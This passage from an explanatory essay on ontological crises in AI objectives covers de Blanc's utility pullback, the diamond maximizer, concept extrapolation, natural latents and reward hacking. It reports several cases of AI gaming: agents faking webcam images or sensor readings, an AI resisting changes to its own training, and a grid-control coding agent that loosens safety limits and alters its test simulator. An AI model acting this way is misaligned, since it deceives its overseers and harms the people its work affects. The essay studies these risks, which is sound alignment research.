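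The correction works for totals but not for individual records, because the ratio doesn't show which 1998 pneumonia deaths would have moved to another cause. A ratio near 1 can also hide a lot of movement. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, but cancer gained deaths that ICD-9 had attributed to pneumonia and lost others to HIV, which ICD-10 accepts as the cause of any cancer.

Ratios can also go out of date when both classifications stay the same, because they depend on what doctors write on death certificates. In 1996, 21,397 deaths were coded as Alzheimer's disease and 11,877 as presenile dementia. By 1998 the figures were 22,725 and 15,672. Since ICD-10 counts nearly all of both as Alzheimer's, the ratio for 1998 would be about (22,725 + 15,672) / 22,725 = 1.69, well above the 1.55 measured on the 1996 deaths. Anderson and colleagues thought it could reach 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999.

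CDC's *Comparability ratio* gives final ratios of 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease. CDC warns that these ratios may not suit figures for a particular age group, race or sex, because the mix of causes of death differs between groups.

Double coding measures the size of a shift, but people must still decide which count is better. Motor-vehicle accidents had a preliminary ratio of 0.8527 because ICD-10 required a certificate to state explicitly that the vehicle had a motor. American officials decided to count vehicle accidents on roads or highways even without that statement, which raised the ratio to 0.9754. They had good reason to think the lower count was wrong, but it came from knowing that vehicles on American roads usually have motors, not from the double coding. For pneumonia, they kept the new rule even though it caused a much larger shift.

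## What happens to an AI's objective when its world model is revised?

American officials could correct their vehicle-accident figures because they already knew what they wanted to count. An AI agent may know nothing about its task beyond the objective its designers gave it, so it has less to guide it when a new world model leaves that objective undefined. This situation is called an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) examines the problem and uses "ontology" to mean the agent's own world model.

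Some revisions to an AI's world model cause no serious problem for its objective. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a world model that includes a transition rule *T*(*z′* | *z*, *a*), the probability that an action *a* takes the world from state *z* to state *z′*. The model may be wrong, as when a pizza delivery drone has a mislabelled map.

If the agent only corrects the probabilities in *T*, the states stay the same and the utility function still applies. The function can stop applying when the agent replaces the states themselves. De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms, the function has no input, and the agent can't compare its plans.

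Designers could prevent this by never letting the world model change, but de Blanc thought an agent with a fixed model would not be very powerful. He also pointed out that programmers can write a utility function by hand only for a model they understand, and they may not understand one the agent has learned.

### The diamond maximizer

The standard example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website started by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It describes a hypothetical program with unlimited computing power that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal leaves out the complexity of human values, and the amount of diamond seems to be exactly defined as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

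Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their program represents each atom by a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds to:

```
atom 1    type 6    bonded to 2, 3, 4, 5
atom 2    type 6    bonded to 1, 6, 7, 8
```

The utility function counts the atoms of type 6 that have exactly four neighbours of type 6. Later the program learns nuclear physics and adopts a model of protons, neutrons and electrons, in which nothing has a type number. A chemist would decide that type 6, or carbon, had always been the element with six protons in its nucleus, and would keep counting. Arbital's page on the problem, which dates from 2016 or earlier, calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody had a general formula for it.

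The programmers don't know what diamonds are ultimately made of, and they may not know how the program represents diamonds internally. According to Arbital, the second gap will probably cause trouble first. A program could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics, and the old utility function would no longer fit the new representation.

After a revision, the objective may find nothing to count, or it may count the wrong thing. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, ranked the possible outcomes in 2011, and Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, reproduces his ranking:

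| Result of the revision | Danger, according to Armstrong |
|---|---|
| The AI can't make sense of the world | None |
| The objective is scrambled, and the AI can't affect its value | Low |
| The objective is scrambled, but the AI can affect its value | Very high |
| The objective resembles the old one, with a lot of noise | Maximal |
| The objective resembles the old one, with a little noise | High |

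These are one person's judgements, and no experiment supports them. But a nearly correct objective could plausibly be more dangerous than a completely scrambled one, because people are less likely to notice the change.

### Three kinds of revision

Pärnpuu argues that the ontology identification problem is really several problems of very different difficulty. His cases and Armstrong's suggest three main kinds of revision:

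| Revision | Example | What the old objective needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finer detail | A carbon atom turns out to have parts | A rule that links the old description to the new one |
| A redrawn boundary | Doctors learn to restart stopped hearts | A choice between possible successors |
| No successor | Physicists give up the Greek elements | A new objective, or the reason behind the old one |

Revisions that add finer detail are usually the easiest to deal with, because a rule can link the old terms to the new ones. Philosophers of science call such a rule a bridge law. For carbon, it could be "something is a carbon atom if and only if its nucleus has six protons". Anyone who has this rule can rewrite the diamond count for the nuclear model.

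Some questions can still arise in the finer model that couldn't be expressed in the old one. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds, so a diamond maximizer could reasonably count it or leave it out. The six-proton rule counts it, perhaps without anyone having considered it. Arbital compares this to the moral status of chimpanzees. If "person" turns out to mean a certain combination of brain regions and abilities, then whoever specifies that combination also decides whether a chimpanzee qualifies.

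Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, give an example of a redrawn boundary. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart always came with permanent unconsciousness and a decaying brain. A police AI with this definition would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons for causing multiple deaths. Doctors generally use brain death instead, and would have to change the definition again if they learned to repair brains.

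A concept can also have more than one good successor. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that the old idea of a hot day has led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the neuroscience of feeling hot. The old idea doesn't determine which successor an AI should use. An AI that controls a chemical reaction needs the physicist's definition, while one that keeps people comfortable needs the neuroscience.

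Armstrong's example of a concept without a successor is the ancient Greek theory of the elements, because nothing in modern physics corresponds to its air and fire. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that people still talk about air and fire and mostly agree on what they are. So whether an objective survives the loss of the theory depends on how it uses the terms. "Keep the air in this room fresh" survives, but "return each element to its natural place" does not. Pärnpuu adds goals whose object never existed, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister. No translation could make that goal achievable, though the person might have had a reason for it, such as wanting company, that a different goal would satisfy.

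People disagree about how to classify some revisions. Pärnpuu, following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, puts the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's among the hardest cases, because "mass" changed its meaning and no logical rule connects the two concepts. But Armstrong says energy had only one real successor in that move. The disagreement matters little for most practical objectives, since the two theories make almost identical predictions at everyday speeds, but it would matter for an objective about particles moving near the speed of light.

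*Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers on AI for usually choosing examples whose resolution people would find fairly obvious. Carbon is one such example, so a method that handled carbon might still fail on death.

### Objectives about sensory input

One way to avoid translation is to state the objective in terms of the agent's sensor inputs, because, as de Blanc notes, the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. For example, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, maximizes the numbers that arrive through a reward channel, whatever it believes produces them. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) takes a similar approach in modeling an agent that revises its beliefs about causes. It represents the agent's utility as one variable and suggests it is reasonable to assume that the agent observes this variable after any action.

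Designers usually want an AI to change the world, and its sensors only provide evidence of that change. If the objective is to receive pictures of diamonds, an agent can succeed by building a device that takes over its webcam and displays such pictures. Franklin and colleagues give the example of an AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide as measured by a network of sensors, and learns to generate false readings. De Blanc rejects sensory objectives for this reason.

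An objective defined by webcam images may not survive every upgrade. If engineers replace the webcam with an infrared camera, the possible inputs change, and somebody has to decide which infrared images count as showing diamonds. An objective could instead refer to whatever causes the images, which would rule out a fake display of diamonds. But the agent can identify causes only by using its world model, so revising that model could again leave the objective undefined.

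### Keeping the old model

The designers could also forbid the agent to abandon the model in which they wrote the objective. Arbital describes such an agent, AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes made of classical atoms. Each universe also contains the agent's computer, with a fixed rule for turning simulated light into webcam images. The diamond count is therefore defined in every universe the agent considers.

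When experiments reveal quantum effects, AIXI-atomic has to explain them with classical atoms. The simplest explanation available is that an enormous computer made of these atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside the simulation. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

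Letting the agent believe in quantum physics doesn't help if its objective still counts only indivisible carbon atoms. Suppose the agent assigns a small probability *ε* to a universe made of classical atoms and the rest to a quantum one, where its count is always zero. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = (1 − *ε*) × 0 + *ε* × (expected diamond in the classical universe, given *a*).

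The first term is the same for every action, so the second determines the choice, however small *ε* is. The agent behaves as if the quantum universe were impossible. This also casts doubt on Armstrong's "low" rating for an objective whose value the AI can't affect, because an agent that assigned even a tiny probability to being able to affect it might take drastic action on that basis.

A more moderate design would make predictions with the new model and use the old one only for scoring. The agent would then need to map states predicted by the new model to states in the old one. Both models share the same observations, so the agent could predict its future webcam images with the new model and use the old one to infer how many diamonds they show. But a plan to fake the images would score well unless the old model could tell they were fake. Alternatively, the agent could translate the states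 directly, as de Blanc's own method does. This amounts to a pullback, like the view that kept MediaWiki's old queries running.

### Extending concepts from examples

Armstrong's approach relies less on definitions. He uses "model splintering" for what happens when the features behind a goal stop occurring together, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal to the new situation. In one of his examples, an AI learns from pictures of faces, where every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". The AI gets a reward for the "happy" pictures, but they don't show whether the smile or the word matters. Then it gains the ability to change the text, and pictures appear in which a sad face has the word "happy" on it.

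Armstrong's group built a benchmark for this situation. When the features no longer occur together, the AI should produce several candidate reward rules, such as "count smiles" and "count the word", so that someone can choose between them.

The new data determines which candidates are worth considering. Armstrong illustrates this with pictures of two digits, one above the other. In the labelled examples, both digits are 0 or both are 1. If the AI later sees many unlabelled pictures with a 0 above a 1, it has reason to separate "the top digit is 0" from "the bottom digit is 0". If it sees pictures that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it should separate the halves instead. A designer who listed the possible ambiguities in advance would probably miss some.

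Armstrong has also worked on a formal way to compare models. An old model might relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by the ideal gas law, while a new one describes atoms bouncing around. The new model's predictions are translated into pressure, volume and temperature. If they match the old model's predictions, the new model only adds detail. If the gas contains several types of atom, the predictions may differ, which is a warning that an objective based on the old law needs attention. This resembles the test for a conservative extension, which also checks for new conclusions in the old vocabulary. Armstrong is not sure that his formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking.

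If nobody is available to choose between the candidates, the AI could look for a plan that does well on all of them. Armstrong suggests adding their logarithms, though he calls this a placeholder for a better method. Suppose one plan produces 100 smiling faces and 1 "happy" label, and another produces 40 of each. The AI compares

log 100 + log 1 = log 100 with log 40 + log 40 = log 1,600,

and picks the balanced plan. A simple total would have favoured the lopsided one, 101 to 80.

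Filan pointed out that this fails for candidates that are direct opposites. The record of Bitcoin transactions grows almost every day, so almost every day is new in some respect. A person's wish for a high bank balance could mean "always high", or "high until the record reaches a certain length, then low". Both fit the past evidence, but past that length no balance satisfies both. Armstrong replied that an AI should ignore such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour points to one. That is sensible, but it requires judging which changes are relevant, and he admits that this judgement comes from people.

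There is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Franklin and colleagues describe a medical image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs but was detecting the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run right. The evidence that extrapolation can solve the problem is much weaker. Armstrong believes that an AI trained on videos of happy people could work out fairly easily that the intended goal was real happiness, but he says he has not proved it.

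### Asking people

An AI that knows its objective is ambiguous could ask its programmers what they meant. Similarly, SNOMED CT sometimes lists several replacements for a retired term and leaves the choice to a clinician. An objection on Arbital is that the AI also needs a concept of "programmer", which a revision can disrupt. If the concept refers to things made of carbon atoms and the new model contains only quantum fields, the AI may not know whom to ask.

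This objection seems strongest for a complete change of physics. A program that finds a better way to represent diamonds should still be able to send a message to the same address. Pärnpuu wrote in 2016 that the ontology identification problem had not yet become practical, partly because programmers could still make changes by hand. He expected manual changes to get harder as systems learned things their makers didn't understand, since the makers would then struggle to understand the question.

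An AI that learns what people want by watching their choices can also misread them if it ignores what they believe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which discusses AI systems that are uncertain about human preferences, warns against this mistake. For example, someone might buy a piece of glass believing it is a diamond. An AI that knows it is glass, and assumes the buyer knows too, will conclude that the buyer likes glass. Each revision that improves the AI's model but not the buyer's gives it more chances to make this mistake. The paper also raises, but does not answer, the question of how its approach could work when the definition of a state changes over time.

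People may not have an answer ready, either. Before anyone knew about neutrons, no jeweller had an opinion on carbon-14. *Constituting What Counts* (2026) argues that people and AI systems each build their own picture of what exists, and that these pictures don't automatically align. It proposes building a "meeting point" where the two can interact, instead of teaching the AI the one right picture. This approach suits questions like the one about carbon-14, where the answer partly depends on what people decide.

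### Is there really a crisis?

One objection to this whole line of work is that it misdescribes the problem, because an agent that can consider enough possibilities never abandons its first model. AIXI, for example, considers every computer program that could be producing its input. Discovering quantum physics would only shift probability among these programs without changing its set of hypotheses, so no crisis would occur.

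This is right about AIXI, but it doesn't help anyone who wants an AI to make diamonds. According to Arbital, no general rule can find the diamonds in an arbitrary program that predicts webcam images. The program might even simulate a civilization whose scientists make the predictions. A function that looked for diamonds would then have to find the scientists and decode their thoughts. The designers therefore face the difficulty when they write the objective, before the model changes. If they restrict the hypotheses to ones they can read, they get AIXI-atomic, whose objective is always defined but no longer means what they intended.

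De Blanc partly anticipated the objection. He described a single change from an old model to a new one to simplify the discussion. In practice, he expected programmers to write the utility function for one model and have software translate it to a family of others before they switched the agent on, so the agent would have a complete objective from the start. But the programmers would have to include the right model in the family, and they can't do that for physics nobody has discovered.

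Pärnpuu also considers the objection that the problem affects only certain designs. Some researchers want to build open-ended systems that choose and change their own goals, and these would have no original goal to preserve. He answers that even these systems need some connection between their current goal and their actions while their models change. This is true, but it is a much weaker requirement than keeping the goal a designer intended.

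Some current agents revise explicit world models. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes one for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The agent sorts what it sees into objects with types and properties, and records what each action does to each type. If the same action has different effects in what seems to be the same situation, and the game involves no chance, the model must be missing a distinction, such as one between red blocks that move and blue blocks that don't. The agent then revises its model of the objects, the rules and the reward. However, it treats the reward as something to discover, so it has no fixed objective to preserve. Its method detects when a model needs finer detail, but doesn't determine what an old goal should mean after the revision.

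The most serious objection is that modern systems learn from data and rewards, so nobody writes their utility function by hand. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the AI researcher Alex Turner describes how training might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds without anyone defining "diamond". The AI first learns about the world from a large dataset and human demonstrations. Trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other objects substituted for them. Because the AI already has a concept of diamond, Turner expects this training to attach its motivation to that concept. It would then seek typical diamonds, and borderline cases would matter little.

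Turner also explains why the motivation might survive later learning. As the AI's world model develops, rewards continue to strengthen whatever concept is guiding it to diamonds, which should keep that concept in use. Once the AI can reason about its own training, it should avoid changes that would lead it to make fewer diamonds. Turner calls this a story with many made-up details and reports no experiment.

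Nate Soares, another AI researcher, replied in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that such training would also produce goals about glittering things, stones cut in a certain way, or being near diamonds. After reflecting on these goals and resolving the conflicts between them, the AI might settle on something other than diamond. The CoinRun agents that learned to run right make this worry more credible, although they were far simpler than the AI in Turner's story.

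Turner answered that an AI strongly motivated by diamonds would reject any plan that didn't lead to actual diamonds. That works only if the AI can still recognize a diamond after its world model has changed, which Turner's original post lists as an open question. An AI might first think of itself as a robot with a body, then learn that it is running on many computers in a server farm. If it wanted to be near diamonds, it would have to work out what "near" now meant.

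## Can an objective be translated in the way an old database query is?

De Blanc proposed translating an AI's objective with a pullback, like the view that kept MediaWiki's old queries working. Suppose *U* gives a number to each state of the old world model, and a map *φ* takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one. The new objective is then

*U′*(*s*) = *U*(*φ*(*s*)),

or *U* ∘ *φ* for short. An old query on a view has the same form, with the view in place of *φ* and the query in place of *U*.

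A view produces definite rows, but de Blanc's *φ* can produce probabilities, because a new state may resemble several old ones. If *φ*(*i* | *s*) is the probability that new state *s* corresponds to old state *i*, the new utility is the weighted average

*U′*(*s*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *φ*(*i* | *s*) × *U*(*i*).

### How to find the map

An administrator writes a view by hand, but de Blanc's agent has to find *φ* by comparing the two models. He wanted the result to depend only on the models' structure, not on the names of their states, whereas PROMPTDiff started from terms with identical names. If the two models have the same structure, *φ* should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be close to exact.

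De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the agent from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces certain sensor readings. The actions and readings are the same in both models, which gives the search something fixed to work from. He also adds a second map, *ψ*, from old states to new ones. (He writes it as *φ*⁻¹, although it may not be a true inverse.) Good maps should let each model simulate the other:

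1. Take a new state and use *φ* to translate it into the old model.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will do.
3. Use *ψ* to translate the prediction into the new model.
4. Compare the result with the new model's own prediction.

Let *T₀ˣ* and *T₁ˣ* be the matrices of transition probabilities for action *x* in the old and new models, and let *A₀* and *A₁* be the matrices of sensor probabilities. The four steps then test whether *ψT₀ˣφ* is close to *T₁ˣ*. The reverse test compares *φT₁ˣψ* with *T₀ˣ*. The models should also predict similar sensor readings, so *A₀φ* should be close to *A₁*, and *A₁ψ* close to *A₀*.

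De Blanc measures each gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero if the two predictions are identical, and large if *Q* gives a low probability to something that *P* expects. The program looks for the *φ* and *ψ* with the smallest total:

Σ<sub>*x*</sub> [*D*(*T₁ˣ* ‖ *ψT₀ˣφ*) + *D*(*T₀ˣ* ‖ *φT₁ˣψ*)] + *D*(*A₁* ‖ *A₀φ*) + *D*(*A₀* ‖ *A₁ψ*).

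The formula printed in de Blanc's paper has an extra matrix in each sensor term, so the dimensions don't match. The version here follows the paper's prose description instead.

### A corridor with one more square

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. His program searched from random starting points and got stuck in several different solutions. The best of ten runs produced this *φ*, in which each column translates one new square:

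| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match the ends, and the middle square is about equally likely to be either of the old inner squares. De Blanc's agent had the goal of standing at the right end, which survives intact. Applying the same map to two other goals gives less tidy results:

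| Old objective | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the second square | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stand in the third square | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

An agent that wants to stand in the second square will still go there if it can. But it would choose a certainty of reaching the middle square over a 40% chance of reaching the second, because the expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.4. Its designers probably didn't intend the middle square to have any value.

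The goal of standing in the third square has become the goal of standing in the fourth. That is right if the designers meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if they meant "third from the left". Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old corridor, so *U* doesn't determine which one they meant, and comparing the two models can't settle it.

De Blanc says that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the initial information. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but his matrices return the middle square to itself only 28% of the time. Moving left from the middle square takes the agent to the second square, but the translated prediction gives that outcome only a 35% chance. Even the best map he found is therefore rough for part of a five-state world. He describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

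### Splits, merges and new kinds of matter

Database migrations suggest which revisions a pullback can handle. In *"Generalised" models*, Armstrong distinguishes refinement, where one old state becomes several new ones, from coarse-graining, where several old states become one. He thinks most changes of model are refinements followed by better probabilities.

Refinement is the easy case. When the diamond maximizer discovers isotopes, carbon-12 and carbon-14 both map back to "carbon", so no probabilities are necessary and *U* ∘ *φ* gives every arrangement of atoms the same score as before. The objective's designers may still decide that they don't want carbon-14. *Ontology identification*, the LessWrong copy of Arbital's page on the diamond maximizer, suggests treating two problems separately: how to redefine carbon if it had only one isotope, and how to find the edge cases and ask about them.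 A pullback addresses only the first problem.

Merging states can destroy the objective. Suppose that, to save memory, the AI adopts a model that records how much carbon is in each place but not how the atoms are bonded, so diamond and graphite become the same state. If 1% of the carbon in past data was diamond, a probabilistic *φ* might score every tonne of carbon as 10 kilograms of diamond. The AI could then score highly by collecting soot instead of diamond.

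In general, let *c*(*s*) be the new state that old state *s* becomes. The objective survives the merge only if

*U*(*s*) = *U*(*t*) whenever *c*(*s*) = *c*(*t*).

Designers can check this condition before they allow a simplification. If it fails, they can have the model keep an extra variable for the type of bond, even if that variable no longer helps with prediction. The administrator who added the column `is_current` before merging MediaWiki's tables used the same remedy.

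A new state may also have no old counterpart. For example, new physics might predict a hard, clear solid made from carbon nuclei, whose structure no list of bonds can describe. De Blanc's method would still translate it, because the probabilities in each column of *φ* must add up to 1. The map has no option for "none of these", so it would spread the new material over whichever old states behaved most like it.

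### Sure diamonds and disputed ones

Certain answers, the database method of keeping only what holds under every admissible completion of the data, offer a more cautious treatment. Suppose that plan A would produce 100 units of undoubted diamond and 20 units of the new solid, while plan B would produce 90 and 60. Let *v* be the value of a disputed unit, somewhere between 0 (not diamond at all) and 1 (as good as diamond):

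| Plan | Sure | Disputed | Total if *v* = 0 | Total if *v* = 0.5 | Total if *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| B | 90 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |

An agent that counts only certain diamonds judges each plan by its worst case and picks A, while an agent that uses the midpoint picks B. Neither "A is better" nor "B is better" is a certain answer, since each is false for some values of *v*. A database can report that the answer is unknown, but an agent has to choose a plan, so it needs a decision rule that database theory doesn't supply.

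The worst-case rule is safer if the new solid turns out to be worthless, but it can be destructive. Under this rule, a plan that broke up all the disputed material to make one more sure unit, leaving 101 sure units and no disputed ones, would beat plan A. The rule would be terrible if the disputed cases were beings who might or might not count as people.

*Ontology identification* recommends asking the programmers, especially if different meanings lead to different strategies, and advises against maximizing a probabilistic mixture of the possible meanings. Armstrong's post *Reward splintering for AI design* also has the AI check with people at first, then adopt a conservative mix of the interpretations that remain possible. In the example, the plans tie when 100 + 20*v* = 90 + 60*v*, or *v* = 0.25, so the programmers can choose between them without fully defining diamond. They only have to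 decide whether a disputed unit is worth more than a quarter of a sure one.

### Concepts that a new model must contain

None of this helps if no good *φ* exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, looked for conditions that guarantee a translation between two models. They compare the models' latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain its observations without observing them directly. Let *X₁* and *X₂* be two observable parts of the world, and let Λ be a latent variable. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

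- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X₁* provides no further information about *X₂*. In symbols, *P*(*X₁*, *X₂* | Λ) = *P*(*X₁* | Λ) × *P*(*X₂* | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** *X₁* alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X₂* alone.

Temperature is the main physical example. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, two well-separated portions give almost the same precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in the other, so the temperature also mediates between the two portions.

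Their translatability theorem concerns two models that make the same predictions about *X₁* and *X₂*, each with a latent variable that mediates between *X₁* and *X₂*. The old model's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the new model's latent, whatever the new one is, if and only if the old latent is natural.

The "if" part holds because the new latent must account for everything the two portions of gas have in common. The temperature can be computed from either portion, so the new latent must contain it too. For "only if", Wentworth and Lorell point out that the new model could use *X₁* or *X₂* itself as its latent variable. The old latent must therefore be computable from either one, which is the redundancy condition.

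This bears on de Blanc's agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature. If its quantum model makes the same predictions as the old one about the two portions of gas and accounts for what the portions share, some function *f* recovers the old temperature from the new latent. The objective becomes *U* ∘ *f*, another pullback. The designers could test whether a concept is natural before knowing what the next model will look like, which Wentworth and Lorell describe as a way to guarantee "forward-compatibility". But the theorem only shows that *f* exists, so someone still has to find it.

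The result also tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown. One batch nearly always shows which side came up more often in the other, unless the coin is almost fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the remaining uncertainty about the majority side averages 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side, compared with 1 bit for having no information.

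But many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if *X₁* and *X₂* each fully determine some shared quantity and are independent given that quantity. The argument for "if" is less demanding, because it needs only redundancy from the old concept, as long as the new latent mediates. "This stone is diamond" might qualify, since any chip of the stone would show it. "The amount of diamond in the universe" would not, because one chip reveals nothing about how many other stones there are. The designers would have to build the total from local judgements. Many things people care about, such as whether a patient freely consented to an operation, may not be recoverable from each of two separate observations either.

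### When the models predict different things

The theorem's strongest assumption is that both models predict the same observations. This fails in de Blanc's corridor, where the old model predicts a view of the right end after three moves from the left end, and the new model predicts it after four. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing there, although "stand at the right end" happened to translate well.

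This problem will be common, because a wrong prediction is one of the main reasons to revise a model. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the models need to agree only about the two parts of the world in question. For example, nuclear physics changed what physicists expected from radioactive materials without changing what a jeweller expects from two chips of the same diamond.

An earlier post from the same line of research, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, shows that near-agreement may not be enough. It describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so roughly 50 bits of evidence could change either agent's mind, which is tiny compared with a million bits. Yet the natural latent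 is the whole message for one agent and empty for the other.

A commenter on the post doubted that this was a fault, since a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a subject. That seems correct for science, but it is a problem for an objective, because a small amount of evidence could remove the concept that the objective depends on. The post partly fixes the problem by constructing the latents so that their implications for the observations stay similar when the models are similar. The general bound gets weaker as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it "mediocre".

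Real world models also have many concepts at different levels, not just one latent variable. Condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, extends the approach to this case. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, which form two larger groups. A good model has separate variables for the centre of each cluster and each group, so explaining any point requires only the variables relevant to it.

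If two models organise their variables perfectly in this sense, each concept in one is a function of the matching concept in the other and the broader concepts above it. This guarantee is weaker than Wentworth and Lorell's, since translating a cluster's centre may also require information about its group. *Condensation and relevance* explains that the theory still assumes the agents agree on some observations, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

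### An optimizer looks for the errors

The most important difference from a database is how the translation is used. An administrator who writes a view usually knows what both sets of tables mean, and a query that uses the view only reads the data. An AI would have to learn *φ* and would then act on the results. Suppose *φ* misclassifies one cheap kind of glass as diamond. In a database with a few pieces of that glass, the diamond count would be slightly too high. An AI maximizing the count would have a reason to fill warehouses with the glass.

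*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of this effect. A system can produce three outputs, and its reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature:

| Output | Usual frequency | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

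At the usual frequencies, the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88, so a test on ordinary outputs would make the reward look good. But output 3 has the highest reward and the lowest quality, so a system that always picks the highest reward lowers the average quality from 0.74 to 0.4. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimization pushes systems towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores become unreliable. A learned *φ* would have the same weakness if the AI created states unlike those used to fit the map.

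How bad this gets depends on the size of the rare errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimizing an imperfect measure stays useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, but that further optimization can become useless or harmful if the errors are more common. A *φ* that was never more than 5% wrong about the amount of diamond would be fairly safe, unlike one that was usually exact but occasionally counted a gram of glass as a million tonnes of diamond.

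A more general result in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) rules out a translation that is imperfect but never misleading. If the reward that the designers intended and the one that *φ* produces don't rank all policies (rules for choosing actions) identically, they rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one of them gives every policy the same score. This holds for any set of policies that allows small, free adjustments to the probabilities of actions. When the adjustments that most improve the two scores point in different directions, some small adjustment will raise one score and lower the other.

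The paper extends this earlier result from rewards to world models. Even with a perfect objective, an agent can rank policies wrongly because its predictions are slightly off. But the theorem shows only that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, not that the mistake is large or that the agent will make it.

The paper also bounds the loss that prediction errors can cause. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, that the two models' predictions for one step differ by at most *δ*, and that the agent plans about *H* steps ahead. If one policy scores higher than another under the first model but lower under the second, the two margins can't both exceed about *δH*². With *δ* = 0.001, this limit is 0.1 when *H* is 10, which is 1% of the maximum total reward, and 10 when *H* is 100, which is 10% of the maximum.

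Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the stronger claim that, under their conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes will do worse than one that acts at random, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In their example, a coding agent that runs a power grid is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which an incompetent agent could not have done.

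Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this by allowing groups of outcomes with the same value, but real preferences probably generalize in richer ways, possibly because of natural latents. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how the danger arises than of how likely it is. It still suggests that even a perfect translation *φ* can carry over only the preferences that the designers expressed.

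### Ways to protect the translation

One reply is to optimize less. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that balances its reward against the distance from a safe starting policy. The number *λ* measures how hard it optimizes. In the example with three outputs, this gives each output a probability proportional to its usual frequency times *e*<sup>*λ* × reward</sup>, with these results:

| *λ* | 0 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
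|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

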